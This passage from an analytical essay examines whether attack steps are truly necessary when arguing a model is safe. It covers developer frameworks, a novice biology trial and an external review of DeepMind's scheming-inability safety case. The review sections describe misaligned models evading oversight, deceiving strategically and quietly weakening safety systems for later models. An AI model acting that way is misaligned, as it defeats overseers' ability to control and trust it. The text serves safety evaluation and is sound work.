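- "They must get money from customers" is true of any business by definition, but it gives investigators nothing in particular to look for.

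Even the last claim applies only to people who use spam to sell things. Someone who sends emails to spread malicious software doesn't need a merchant account.

Measured scarcity therefore supports the claim that a step is hard to avoid, but not the stronger claim that it is unavoidable. The weaker claim can be enough for a defender who wants to reduce crime. *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals* (Park, 2016) likewise found that cutting off payments could limit services that knock websites offline for a fee. Claiming that attackers cannot avoid a step requires stronger evidence, because the claim is false if even one determined adversary overcomes the difficulty.

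AI evaluators face a further difficulty because the model they are testing may itself end the scarcity that makes a step unavoidable. For example, an analyst might claim that attackers need one of the few skilled programmers willing to work for criminals. If a new model can do the programmer's job, data collected before its release no longer support that claim.

### Skills that seem to depend on other skills

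Evaluators of AI models often have no market to measure, so they look at how abilities build on each other. Pistillo and Stix took their idea of "but for" skills from event trees, which engineers use to describe how nuclear power plant accidents could develop. They place the skills on a gradient that ends at a "red line", a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards.

In Pistillo and Stix's example, a vault thief can avoid locksmithing by bribing a guard. If he has to open the lock himself, they say, he needs technical knowledge of locks and manual skill. Before that, he must be able to see or feel the vault and hold the tools. Does he need all of these abilities?

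Someone trying to open a vault may not need technical knowledge. If the vault has a four-digit electronic lock that allows unlimited attempts, he can try all 10,000 codes. At five seconds each, this takes at most about 14 hours and requires only patience. An apprentice can also learn to open one type of lock by copying her teacher, and find out later how it works. A language model might have the technical knowledge but no practical skill. The order in which people usually learn things is therefore weak evidence about what a skill requires, especially for a machine.

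Other links are much safer to call unavoidable. Pistillo and Stix also sketch a chain for scheming, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. The chain includes three abilities: achieving goals, achieving them covertly, and achieving them covertly under strong oversight. The last includes the other two by definition, so no system could have it without them. Other links concern what a system must be able to reason about before it can act in a certain way, and those need evidence from actual systems. Pistillo and Stix offer the chain only as an illustration, and they recommend eventually replacing such lists with a network that shows how the skills are connected.

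Uncertainty also builds up along a chain of requirements. Burglary depends on hand-eye coordination through locksmithing only if burglary requires locksmithing and locksmithing requires hand-eye coordination. If an analyst is 90 percent sure of each of three links in a chain, and her doubts about them are independent, she should be only about 73 percent sure that the whole chain holds. The last skill in the chain might still be necessary for some other reason, but she would need to give that reason.

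To test whether an earlier skill is necessary for a later one, an analyst can look for a model that has the later skill but lacks the earlier one. Suppose she finds 30 models with the later skill, and all of them also have the earlier one. By a rule of thumb called the rule of three, if a random sample of n contains no exceptions, the true rate of exceptions could still plausibly be as high as 3/n, which here is 10 percent. AI models also aren't a random sample, since developers train many of them in similar ways, and a new training method could produce the first exception.

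### Agreement among experts

If evidence about models is limited, developers may ask experts which precursors are necessary. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, proposes that they agree on a standard list. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, could start the work, and organizations such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) could continue it with experts from industry, government and universities.

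Pistillo acknowledges that the list could be incomplete, that experts could disagree about what leads to catastrophe, and that an ISO standard usually takes about three years to develop, while AI capabilities change quickly. He replies that experts could begin with what they agree on, and that the list would need regular updates.

Listing the precursors that experts agree on is a reasonable way to create a shared vocabulary. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) names clearer early warnings and more consistency between developers among the benefits of such a list, and even an incomplete list could provide both. But expert agreement is a poor way to establish that a precursor is necessary. An expert who disagrees may know of a route that avoids it, and one workable route disproves necessity no matter how many experts voted the other way. A standards body that publishes only the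 points of agreement could leave out the most important objection.

Agreement is also weak evidence when the experts picture the attack in the same way. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50 percent chance that some route avoids the step. She asks five experts, each of whom would have a 30 percent chance of finding such a route if it existed, and none of them finds one. If they searched independently, the chance that all five would miss an existing route is 0.7^5, or about 17 percent. The probability that the route exists then falls from 50 percent to

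(0.5 × 0.17) / (0.5 × 0.17 + 0.5) ≈ 14 percent

Suppose the experts all learned from the same cases, so that if one misses the route, they all do. The chance that they miss it is then 70 percent, and the probability that it exists falls only to about 41 percent. Asking another 15 experts with the same training wouldn't change this figure. The experts' shared mistake about Iraq may have arisen this way.

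The analyst should also ask the experts why they think the step is necessary. If they cite a physical law, she can check the physics herself, and her claim no longer depends on how many of them agree. If they say only that every attack they have seen included the step, she has learned about past attacks but not whether a future attack could avoid it.

### When a necessity claim expires

A claim can be correct for decades and then become false. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, and the last known samples eventually went to two secure laboratories, in the United States and Russia. Governments and scientists argued for years about whether to destroy them. Many people assumed that anyone who wanted the virus would need a stored sample, and that guarding or destroying the samples would therefore prevent its return.

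Gene synthesis, the manufacture of genetic material from a known sequence, ended that assumption. By the 2010s, advisers to the WHO recognized that destroying the samples could no longer rule out the return of smallpox. Guarding them remained important, but policymakers also had to consider how companies that make synthetic DNA check their customers and orders.

The old assumption depended on what laboratories could do at the time, although it looked like a law of nature because an extinct organism doesn't come back by itself. An analyst can check her own claim for this mistake by asking what someone would have to invent to make it false. A claim that only a new kind of physics could overturn will probably last. If a cheaper or better version of something laboratories already do would be enough, she should say so in the safety case, set a review date, and assign someone to follow the technology.

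### Looking for counterexamples first

Before calling a step necessary, an analyst should try to disprove the claim, because once she has published it or designed tests around it, she has a reason to defend it. The following procedure is based on how the claims above failed.

1. **Write out the claim.** She states the actor, the harm, the resources, the date and what counts as doing the step. She also names the ground, or the weakest one if the claim depends on several.
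2. **Assume that the actor can never do the step but has succeeded anyway, and ask how.** He might have bought or stolen the result, as a state can with fissile material. Someone else might have done the step for him, or he might have had what he needed from the start, like the employee who already has access. He might have used somebody else's account, tried every code, or used a technology that didn't exist when she collected her evidence. The step might also have happened without anyone doing it.
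3. **Ask other people to break the claim.** They should have different backgrounds, work separately and see the claim before they see her list of routes. She should pay them for counterexamples, since a request for opinions encourages them to agree with her.
4. **Check each counterexample.** It doesn't have to be attractive or likely. It only has to be workable for the actor in the claim. If it isn't, she records why. If it is, she must narrow the conditions of the claim, widen the step or give the claim up.
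5. **Redo the tests after any change.** A wider step includes more actions, and the model's earlier failures cover only some of them.
6. **Publish the search along with the claim.** Readers need to know who looked, for how long, which counterexamples she rejected, and when she will look again.

A colleague points out that a power cut would switch off the camera without anyone touching it. This contradicts a claim that seemed defensible earlier, that when the window is shut and barred, a thief with no business in the building and no tools beyond keys can't reach the safe undetected unless somebody switches the camera off.

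The analyst could widen the step to "the camera is off for any reason", but another colleague then suggests that the thief might hang a coat over the lens. She could widen it again, to "the camera doesn't detect him". That would have no counterexamples, because it is part of what "undetected" means, but she would no longer know which of the thief's abilities to test. She would do better to narrow the conditions to ones the owner can check, for instance by requiring a camera with a backup battery and an alarm that sounds when something blocks the view.

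## From an unavoidable step to a test of an AI model

Suppose the owner has bricked up the window, so every remaining route to the safe includes switching off the camera. The analyst tests whether a thief can switch off similar cameras, and he fails every time. She still can't conclude that the safe is out of his reach, because someone else could do this step for him. He has a cousin who installs alarms and would switch the camera off for a share of the money.

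An AI model doesn't have to do every step either, so to draw a conclusion about a model from an unavoidable step, an evaluator needs three links:

1. **The attack needs the step.** Every route open to the stated actor includes it.
2. **The step needs the model's capability.** The actor has no other way to get it done.
3. **The capability needs success on the proxy task.** Any model that could do the real step would also pass the test.

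If all three are true and the model fails the proxy task, the actor can't carry out the attack with this model's help. If any of them is false, he might succeed even though the test result was accurate.

### Which assumptions can evaluators justify?

Barnett and Thiergart list the assumptions behind dangerous-capability evaluations and ask whether anyone could justify them. Their answer often depends on whether the danger comes from people misusing a model or from an AI system acting on its own.

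| Assumption | People misusing a model | An AI system acting on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Complete threat modelling: evaluators have considered every relevant way to cause harm | May be justifiable, but difficult for well-resourced attackers such as states | Substantially harder to justify |
| Proxy validity: a model that fails the proxy task would fail the dangerous task too | Potentially justifiable | No clear way to justify it |
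| Precursor necessity: a model can't gain the dangerous capability without the precursor | Not rigorously justifiable at present | Not rigorously justifiable at present |

The last row has the same entry twice because Barnett and Thiergart don't separate the two risks there.

Misuse is easier to assess because evaluators only have to find the methods that human attackers could find, and they can consult experts in the field. An autonomous system might find a method that no human has thought of. It might also do the dangerous task in a way that no human would, using none of the skills that the proxy task requires.

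Complete threat modelling supports the link between the attack and the step, and proxy validity links the capability to the test. Precursor necessity, the claim that one capability must come before another, concerns future models. Barnett and Thiergart accept that some capabilities predictably come before others. For example, a model will probably manage basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. But researchers have no good method for showing that one capability must come first. Two capabilities can also appear at the same time if they have a common cause, so even a necessary precursor might give no warning.

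None of these three assumptions directly covers whether someone else could supply the step, so an evaluator has to add that question to her threat model.

Barnett and Thiergart's companion paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), is more pessimistic about current practice. Even for misuse, they consider it extremely likely that evaluations miss important threats or fail to bring out a model's full abilities. Most of the twelve companies assessed in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* also scored near zero on written commitments to look for previously unknown risks, although a company may do more than it promises.

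### Who else could do the step?

An actor can complete a route if he can get each step done without the model or the model can do it for him. When a model fails at a step, the evaluator learns that the model can't do that step for him. This stops him only if he can't get the step done without the model either.

The thief with the helpful cousin needs key 1, key 2 and the camera off. The cousin can turn off the camera, but neither of them can get the keys. If a model shows the thief how to get both keys, it makes the theft possible even if it fails to turn off the camera, which is the only step that every route requires.

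A claim about novices may not hold for experts, who can sometimes do the step themselves. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the company's policy on catastrophic risks, lists examples of capabilities that would enable each threat. For chemical and biological weapons threats from actors with low or moderate skill, one example is summarizing technical information for non-experts. Meta doesn't list this for highly skilled actors, who can presumably read the technical literature themselves. If a model explains science badly, that is some evidence about how useful it is to novices, but almost none about how useful it is to experts.

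However, Barnett and Thiergart point out that skilled attackers may find it easier to do the work themselves than to coax it out of a model that is no better at it than they are. This is a reason to worry less about experts, but only until a model can do something they can't, or can do ordinary tasks cheaply on a huge scale.

An attacker can also hire someone to carry out a step. In the earlier version of its policy, Meta (2025) described cyberattacks that AI would make possible for much less than the "cost of services on black market". Meta therefore assumed that attackers could already buy some of this help. If a step is for sale, an attacker whose model fails at it would have to pay for it instead, so anyone claiming that the attacker needs the model should specify the attacker's budget.

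Specialised software may also supply the step. Meta includes designing and running workflows with biological design tools among the capabilities relevant to highly skilled actors. A general-purpose model might then only have to operate the tool, without being able to do the tool's work itself. An evaluator who tests the model without the tool may be testing a skill the attacker doesn't need from the model.

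Finally, another model may supply the missing skill. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report on the practices of AI developers, gives the example of one model that is good at generating ideas but bad at implementing them, and another with the opposite strengths. Two evaluators who tested the models separately could each correctly report that their model lacked an essential skill, but someone with access to both models would have both skills. In its current policy, Meta writes that it "may" explore how its models could add to risk when a task is divided between them and other models.

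Dividing the steps between A and M also leaves out any step that a person and a model may manage together but neither could do alone. To check for this, evaluators have to test people using the model, which is slower and more expensive than testing the model by itself.

An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by limiting her claim to novices who have no helpers, money, specialised software or other AI model. That claim may well be true, but it will cover few of the people she is worried about.

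### When a model can do the step but fails the test

The analyst builds a mock-up of the camera and asks the thief to switch it off through its settings menu. He fails because he can't work the menu. In Room 1, he turns the camera off by pulling out the plug. Her test is a reasonable imitation of how a technician would switch off a camera, but the thief doesn't need a technician's skills.

The same thing could happen with a model. It might fail a test of whether it can find unknown software flaws but still get into a company's network with a password an employee posted online by mistake. An evaluator could test more ways of getting in, but she is unlikely to cover them all.

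A model may even fail a test of the method it would use in a real attack, because its performance depends on its tools and instructions. Barnett and Thiergart describe a benchmark, CyberSecEval 2, on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5 percent of the examples of a common memory flaw. Another project, Naptime, gave the same model different scaffolding, the software that supplies a model's tools and organizes its work. The model then exploited 71 percent of the examples on the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times. The first result therefore did not show that GPT-4 Turbo lacked the capability.

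Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can establish a lower bound on what a model can do but not the upper bound that an inability argument needs. As partial remedies, the Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers test versions of a model with fewer safety restrictions, leave a margin for better techniques, and treat the results as valid for a limited time, since a model that fails now may pass with next year's tools.

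Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) raises a similar concern. It considers the argument that if the company's own testers can't cause harm in a proxy test, outsiders can't cause actual harm, and calls it naive on its own because a bad actor may put in much more effort than the testers. DeepMind compensates in its safeguard tests by giving the testers advantages, such as full knowledge of how the safeguards work. This helps with differences in effort, but not if the testers and the attacker would try different methods.

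### How much a failed test is worth

An evaluator can put rough numbers on the three links. Suppose she is 90 percent sure that the attack needs the step. If it does, she is 80 percent sure that the actor could get the step done only with the model. If both of these are true, she is 90 percent sure that any model capable of the step would pass her test. The probability that all three links hold is

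0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.648, or about 65 percent

The other 35 percent is the chance that her argument has a gap, not the chance that the model is dangerous. A model can be harmless even when the argument for its harmlessness is flawed.

To see how much the failed test should change her mind, suppose she thought beforehand that there was a 20 percent chance that the model would enable this actor to cause the harm. For simplicity, assume that a harmless model always fails the test. Assume also that a dangerous model always passes if the three links hold and always fails if they don't, and that the links are equally likely to hold in either case. After the model fails, the probability that it is dangerous is

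(0.2 × 0.352) / (0.2 × 0.352 + 0.8) ≈ 8 percent

The failed test has cut her estimate by more than half, so it is useful evidence, but nobody would call it proof.

If the actor is an expert who can probably do the step himself, she lowers the 80 percent to 30 percent, and the chance that all three links hold drops to about 24 percent. The same failed test then reduces her estimate only from 20 to 16 percent. To be 95 percent confident in the whole chain, she would need to be about 98 percent sure of each link.

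These probabilities are invented, and real ones would be hard to defend. But even rough numbers can help an evaluator decide where to spend her time. If her doubts are mainly about other suppliers, running the proxy task another hundred times won't help much.

### Bottleneck assessments

The Frontier Model Forum calls this type of test a bottleneck assessment. The developer asks experts which barriers currently prevent severe harm, then tests whether the model could remove them. For instance, if the experts think novices lack practical laboratory skills, the developer tests whether the model can help novices do laboratory work.

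The Forum considers the risk of a model without safeguards sufficiently low if the developer shows that the model lacks at least one bottleneck ability. A single missing ability is enough only if all three links hold. Experts identify the bottlenecks partly by studying historical precedents, which don't include untried attack routes.

The Forum acknowledges that experts may specify a bottleneck wrongly. Its example is the ability to think up new biological threats. A model that fails a test of this ability might still help someone in ways the developer never evaluated, for instance with a known threat. The Forum also notes that building a weapon and stealing one require different tests.

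Developers then have to decide how well a model must perform before they consider the barrier gone. They often use human experts as the benchmark. If a novice using the model does much worse than an expert on an important task, they may take this as evidence that the barrier is still there. As the Forum states, this assumes that the risk becomes unacceptable only as people approach expert level. An attacker who can keep trying after many failures may not need that much skill.

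If a model gets past every bottleneck its developer has identified, the developer may add safeguards or move on to simulating larger parts of an attack. These simulations don't depend on the developer having picked the right bottleneck.

### How developers word their thresholds

Meta's 2025 policy was unusually explicit in reasoning from a necessary step to a test of a model. Meta said it would stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario and the company couldn't reduce the risk. Each scenario described an essential part of the path to a catastrophe. If the model didn't uniquely enable that part, Meta reasoned, nobody could use the model to bring about the catastrophe, because "this essential part is still a barrier".

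The word "uniquely" causes a problem because a model may fail to uniquely enable a step in two ways. It may be unable to do the step, or it may be able to do it but so can something else. In the first case, the step may still be a barrier, though an attacker might find another supplier. In the second, the barrier is already gone. Meta also described the same scenarios as "potentially sufficient" for catastrophe, which is not the same as being essential.

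Besides using this test, Meta said it would not release a model that gave significant help with a scenario until it had reduced the risk.

Meta published a revised policy in April 2026 and announced it in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The main question is now whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario. The phrase "uniquely enable" remains only in part of the definition of the highest risk level, and the corresponding passage no longer contains the inference about an essential barrier. This is an improvement, since a model can contribute substantially to an attack even when the attacker has other options. Meta also admits that it can't claim to have anticipated every scenario.

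The new policy still includes a test that relies on one ability being necessary for another. Meta first gives a model simple hacking challenges, each with a single target and few defences. As an example, it says a model scoring below 75 percent in every category would stay at the "moderate or lower" risk level. The score is the chance of solving a challenge at least once in ten attempts. A model that solves a challenge on only 13 percent of individual attempts would reach the threshold, since 1 − 0.87^10 is about 0.75. It is therefore fairly hard for a capable model to score below the threshold. But Meta still assumes that a model which fails the simple challenges couldn't contribute substantially to a serious attack.

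Meta treats a model that reaches the threshold as high risk until it has tested the model on harder challenges. One of these is to automate any step of an attack that Meta has identified as a current bottleneck. Using a bottleneck as a warning sign requires much weaker assumptions than calling it unavoidable, because automating a step may be dangerous even if some attackers could avoid that step.

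OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes a Critical level for cybersecurity. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches this level if, with little or no human guidance, it can either discover unknown flaws in secure systems or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets. A developer therefore has to rule out both abilities to show that a model is below the threshold.

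In August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out its upcoming model Astra reaching this level. It treated that uncertainty as a reason for caution and tightened security before it had a final answer. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it concluded that Astra did meet the threshold "with the right tools and access". That condition is sensible because other people could supply part of what an attack needs.

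These definitions may soon change. In May, OpenAI (2026) described the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its approach, but by 18 August the company was rewriting it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) explains that cyber thresholds in general are hard to pin down because new vulnerabilities keep appearing, old ones get patched, and a capability that is advanced today may later be common.

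Most developers define dangerous capability levels and compare test results with them, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which covers twelve companies. Such a definition describes what would be enough for danger. A developer who uses a failed proxy task as evidence that a model is below the level also has to show that any model at that level would succeed at the task.

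### A trial with 153 novices

The largest public trial of AI help with practical biology shows how results for individual tasks can differ from results for a whole sequence. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet with the leading language models of mid-2025. Over eight weeks, participants attempted five tasks that together modelled a complex biological workflow.

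The main measure was success at all three core tasks. Four people with AI managed this (5.2 percent), compared with five people without it (6.6 percent). Yet the AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks. When the researchers divided the work into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

These results are compatible because one hard task can keep the completion rate for the whole sequence low. If three tasks had independent success rates of 60, 20 and 50 percent, about 6 percent of people would complete all three. If AI raised the first rate to 80 percent, the share completing all three would rise to only 8 percent, which is one or two more people in a group of 77. An evaluator who measured only the whole sequence would probably miss this effect, even though the first task alone would show a large benefit.

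The trial also found that five novices could complete the core tasks without AI. The researchers had expected one of the tasks to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, but 55 percent of the group without AI succeeded at it. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. An evaluator who had assumed that only AI could get novices past that task would have overlooked instructional videos.

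The main result is very uncertain because so few people finished. It is statistically compatible with AI cutting the completion rate to about a quarter of what it would otherwise be, or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues estimate that their trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so the result doesn't show that the models gave no help.

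The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants didn't combine the tasks into one project. Completing "the whole sequence" meant succeeding at each of the core tasks, which is easier than carrying out a whole real project.

Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate, partly because newer models make fewer errors in biology. They also suggest that experts may benefit more from a model than novices, since experts can spot wrong answers and ask better questions. A developer would need to run the trial with trained biologists to make a claim about them.

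## A published necessity claim and its outside review

In May 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro, in which Phuong and colleagues argued that a misaligned model would need two capabilities to cause severe harm. One was basic situational awareness, the ability to work out and use details of its own deployment. The other was stealth, the ability to get around oversight unnoticed, at the level of the most skilled humans. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and concluded that it lacked at least one of these.

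A year later, Barrett and colleagues (2026) reviewed the argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They praised it for being unusually explicit about its structure and possible defeaters, which also made it easier to criticize.

### One necessary and missing capability is enough

DeepMind's argument runs as follows:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both stealth and situational awareness.
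2. This model lacks stealth or lacks situational awareness.
3. So this model can't cause severe harm.

The first premise claims more than the conclusion needs. The argument succeeds as long as one capability is both necessary and absent. If stealth is necessary and the model lacks it, for example, it doesn't matter whether awareness is also necessary. A critic who shows that stealth is unnecessary refutes the first premise, but the model may still be unable to cause severe harm because it lacks awareness.

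Lacking a capability prevents an attack only if the attack requires that capability. For example, a burglar who needs a key and has one isn't stopped by being unable to climb.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 70 percent chance that stealth is necessary and an 80 percent chance that the model lacks it. That gives a 56 percent chance that the stealth half of the argument works. If her figures for awareness are 60 and 70 percent, the awareness half has a 42 percent chance. If the two halves are independent, the chance that at least one works is

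1 − (0.44 × 0.58) ≈ 74 percent

If a counterexample then cuts her confidence that stealth is necessary from 70 to 10 percent, the total falls to about 47 percent. These figures are invented, and they make the argument look stronger than it is because the two halves aren't really independent. For instance, a model that deliberately did badly on tests could hide both capabilities at once.

Barrett and colleagues doubt that either capability is necessary on its own. A model with stealth but no awareness might find the information it needs in its prompt. A model with awareness but no stealth might persuade employees to relax their oversight, or do harm openly with the support of the people around it. They recommend that DeepMind show the model lacks both. DeepMind would then need only a weaker first premise, that every route requires at least one of the two capabilities, which would make the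 pair a covering set.

### The reviewers' own pathways

The six reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months, roughly four person-months in all. They used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and examining safety cases. It aims for confidence that no remaining credible doubt could change the conclusion. Reviewers using this method look for a stated argument connecting each claim to its evidence, and link every doubt they find to the claim it could undermine.

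Each team member first read the safety case alone, to avoid groupthink. Two later checked its logic, each taking one branch and then criticizing the other's work. The team tried to show that the model was not safe to deploy, because people who write a safety case tend to look for evidence that supports it.

They also drew up their own pathways to severe harm and asked which capabilities each would require.

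| Pathway | Is awareness necessary? | Is stealth necessary? | Plausibility, according to the reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misaligned model weakens safety systems during routine work, and a later model exploits the gaps | Probably | Generally not | Low to moderate, and rising |
| Staff rely on AI until they no longer understand their systems well enough to control them | No | No | High without robust oversight |
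| A misaligned model causes the harm directly | Less than DeepMind assumed, since the deployment may supply some | Less than DeepMind assumed, for the same reason | Low to medium-high, depending on the harm |
| An employee mistakenly gives a model too much access | No, but it helps | No, but it helps | Moderate without further safeguards |

The second and fourth pathways need neither capability, so even the covering set misses them. But a perfectly aligned model could cause harm through the second, and the fourth begins with an employee's mistake, so DeepMind could reasonably answer that it was assessing a different danger.

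The first pathway is harder to dismiss because the model acts deliberately. The reviewers argue, but don't demonstrate, that the model wouldn't need much stealth, since AI systems can produce more changes than people can properly check. They also think this pathway probably requires situational awareness, so the awareness half of DeepMind's argument could still rule it out.

### What the evidence supported

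To support its claim that awareness is necessary, DeepMind appealed to expert consensus and cited two sources. Barrett and colleagues read both. The first, a 2022 report by Cotra, supports the idea that a model needs some awareness to scheme deliberately, but doesn't establish how much. The second, a 2024 paper by Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, also describes failures that require no awareness, such as a model exploiting flaws in how its training rewards it. DeepMind cited other sources on how much awareness is required, but two of them mainly measure awareness in existing models, and none establishes that "basic" awareness is the right threshold.

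The argument that an AI system would need stealth relied on a comparison with employees. DeepMind's premise was that "humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm". If only exceptionally stealthy people can get past ordinary oversight, an AI system under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth too. DeepMind labelled the evidence for this premise "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph, with no formal threat model or worked examples. The paragraph asserted that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company.

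The comparison also assumes that developers will watch AI systems at least as closely as they watch employees, and that the two are alike in the ways that matter for oversight. DeepMind itself had listed reasons to doubt this. An AI system can act faster than a person, has more opportunities to do harm, and may be so good at programming that reviewers can't follow its work. Developers also have economic reasons to supervise it less.

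The test results only partly supported the other premise, that a capability was absent. Nine of the 11 awareness tests were variations on one pattern, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. They judged that the results gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the abilities the tasks measured, but weak support to the claim that it lacked the two capabilities in real use. Much of their doubt is therefore about whether the tasks are good proxies for the capabilities.

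### Two accidents as counterexamples

The reviewers also looked for cases where people under ordinary oversight had caused severe harm. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers around the world. Barrett and colleagues cite estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes, causing losses of more than $460 million.

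DeepMind hadn't defined severe harm, so the reviewers set their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. Knight Capital lost less than half of $1 billion, so by their own definition it is a near miss and not a counterexample. The headline of the article they cite for the CrowdStrike figure says the outage could cost the UK economy "up to £2.3bn". That is an upper estimate, but even half that amount would exceed the threshold.

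The CrowdStrike outage refutes the premise about people as DeepMind worded it. A single faulty change passed through CrowdStrike's ordinary controls and reached millions of computers, without anyone needing exceptional stealth. DeepMind's claim about stealth therefore loses its main support, although it could still be true for another reason. The outage doesn't show whether a scheming model needs situational awareness.

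### The reply that these were accidents

DeepMind could reply that both cases were accidents, whereas its safety case concerns a model deliberately and covertly pursuing its own goals. An engineer who makes an honest mistake has nothing to hide, so her case can't show how much stealth a saboteur would need. Companies also make so many routine changes that a few will go badly wrong by chance, but a saboteur can't rely on chance and has to find a weak point and use it without arousing suspicion.

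This is a good reply, but it doesn't fully restore the claim. Controls that miss an honest error may well miss a deliberate one that looks the same. The saboteur would have to hide only his intention, and only until the change took effect. He would need some stealth, but it's hard to see why he would need as much as the most skilled humans have.

The reply also doesn't fit the claim at the top of the safety case, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", which doesn't mention scheming. The reviewers asked DeepMind what the claim meant before they began, and they understood that the broad wording was deliberate. DeepMind was assuming that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. A developer who relies on oversight in this way can't dismiss an accident that oversight failed to prevent.

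Barrett and colleagues briefly mention a third case, at the French bank Société Générale, that could answer the reply better. They presumably mean the 2008 scandal, in which a trader deliberately concealed huge unauthorized trades. The reviewers say the case didn't involve covert behaviour at the top human level, but they give no details, and DeepMind could answer that the trader was one of the rare people skilled enough to get past ordinary oversight.

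### Narrowing the claim

For the reply to succeed, DeepMind would have to make at least four changes:

1. **Limit the claim to deliberate, covert action.** Some stealth is then necessary by definition, though not necessarily a high level of it.
2. **Reword the premise about people.** It would now say that nobody who acts deliberately can cause severe harm under the stated oversight without top human-level stealth. Accidents would no longer count against it, but cases of insider sabotage or fraud still would.
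3. **Specify the deployment and its oversight.** For example, DeepMind could require that no single approved change reach every user at once. Otherwise a saboteur might imitate the CrowdStrike update. The reviewers couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind alone or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.
4. **Show that the premise carries over to AI.** DeepMind would need evidence that its staff can check the model's work as effectively as an employee's, despite the model's speed and output.

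The narrower claim might read: "In this deployment, with these controls, a misaligned model can't cause more than $1 billion in losses through deliberate covert action unless it has top human-level stealth." A reviewer could check the controls and look for insiders who had caused such losses with less stealth.

Several kinds of severe harm would then fall outside the claim. In one of the reviewers' scenarios, a coding assistant changes the settings of a cloud service, a human approves the change without noticing the risk, and the resulting outage hits airlines and hospitals. This could happen even if the model had no hidden goal. The claim would also exclude harm that results when an employee carelessly grants access, when staff gradually lose the ability to supervise their systems, when a model openly pursues the wrong goal, or when a model acts with the approval of the people in charge.

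DeepMind would need other arguments to address these harms, some of which may be more likely than scheming. The first pathway in the table, in which a model quietly weakens safety systems for its successor, would still fall within the narrower claim, so DeepMind would have to address it too.

### How far the review can be trusted

Barrett and colleagues had little contact with DeepMind beyond the early clarification and a chance for the company to comment on a draft near the end. They worked mainly from published documents and had no description of the full system or its oversight. Some of the gaps they found may therefore be in what DeepMind published rather than in what it knew.

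The reviewers also judged the safety case by the standards for a deployment decision, although they couldn't establish whether DeepMind had used it for one or meant it as research. Some of them had not worked on safety cases before. In one appendix, they attribute to DeepMind the view that both capabilities must be at top human level, but the claim required only basic awareness. The premise about people still fails despite these weaknesses in the review, since anyone can check the CrowdStrike case without access to DeepMind.

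### Later versions of the argument

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) already made the narrower claim that a model needs both capabilities to cause severe harm by sabotaging code, research or decisions. Gemini 3 Pro solved three of 11 awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges. DeepMind called this approach exploratory and set no explicit criteria for accepting the risk.

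It nevertheless relied on the results. Outside testers had found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google DeepMind concluded that this was very unlikely to cause severe harm in the real world because the model lacked sufficient stealth and awareness. That conclusion is much weaker if a model can cause such harm without those capabilities.

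Google DeepMind published a new version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's policy on severe risks, on 17 April, ten days before the date on the review. The new version introduced a "tracked" level for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches this level when it has enough of both that DeepMind can't rule out that it could significantly undermine human control without further safeguards. DeepMind then periodically assesses the remaining risk, including from high-risk uses inside the company, and adds safeguards if necessary.

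The policy defines stealth as the ability to get around basic oversight, which sounds much less demanding than stealth at the level of top humans. DeepMind had used the same definition in its November report. A lower threshold makes it easier to argue that stealth is necessary, but harder to show that a model lacks it.

The policy still depends on necessity claims. Google DeepMind considers the risk from a model acceptable if the model reaches none of the policy's capability levels, because such a model shouldn't have the capabilities that serious harm requires. DeepMind derives the critical levels from the "main foreseeable paths" to harm, so a model might stay below them and still cause harm by a path that DeepMind didn't foresee.

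Other researchers have moved further from the original argument. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) presents a safety case that builds on DeepMind's and inherits its defeaters. According to the paper, many of these would be fatal to an inability argument alone, but they matter less in the new case because it relies mainly on controls and other safeguards. The paper argues that there is a strong case for removing the inability branch altogether. One defeater to that branch remains open, namely that an AI system may use strategies no human would, so comparing it with people may understate the risk.

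## What to claim when no step is shared by all routes

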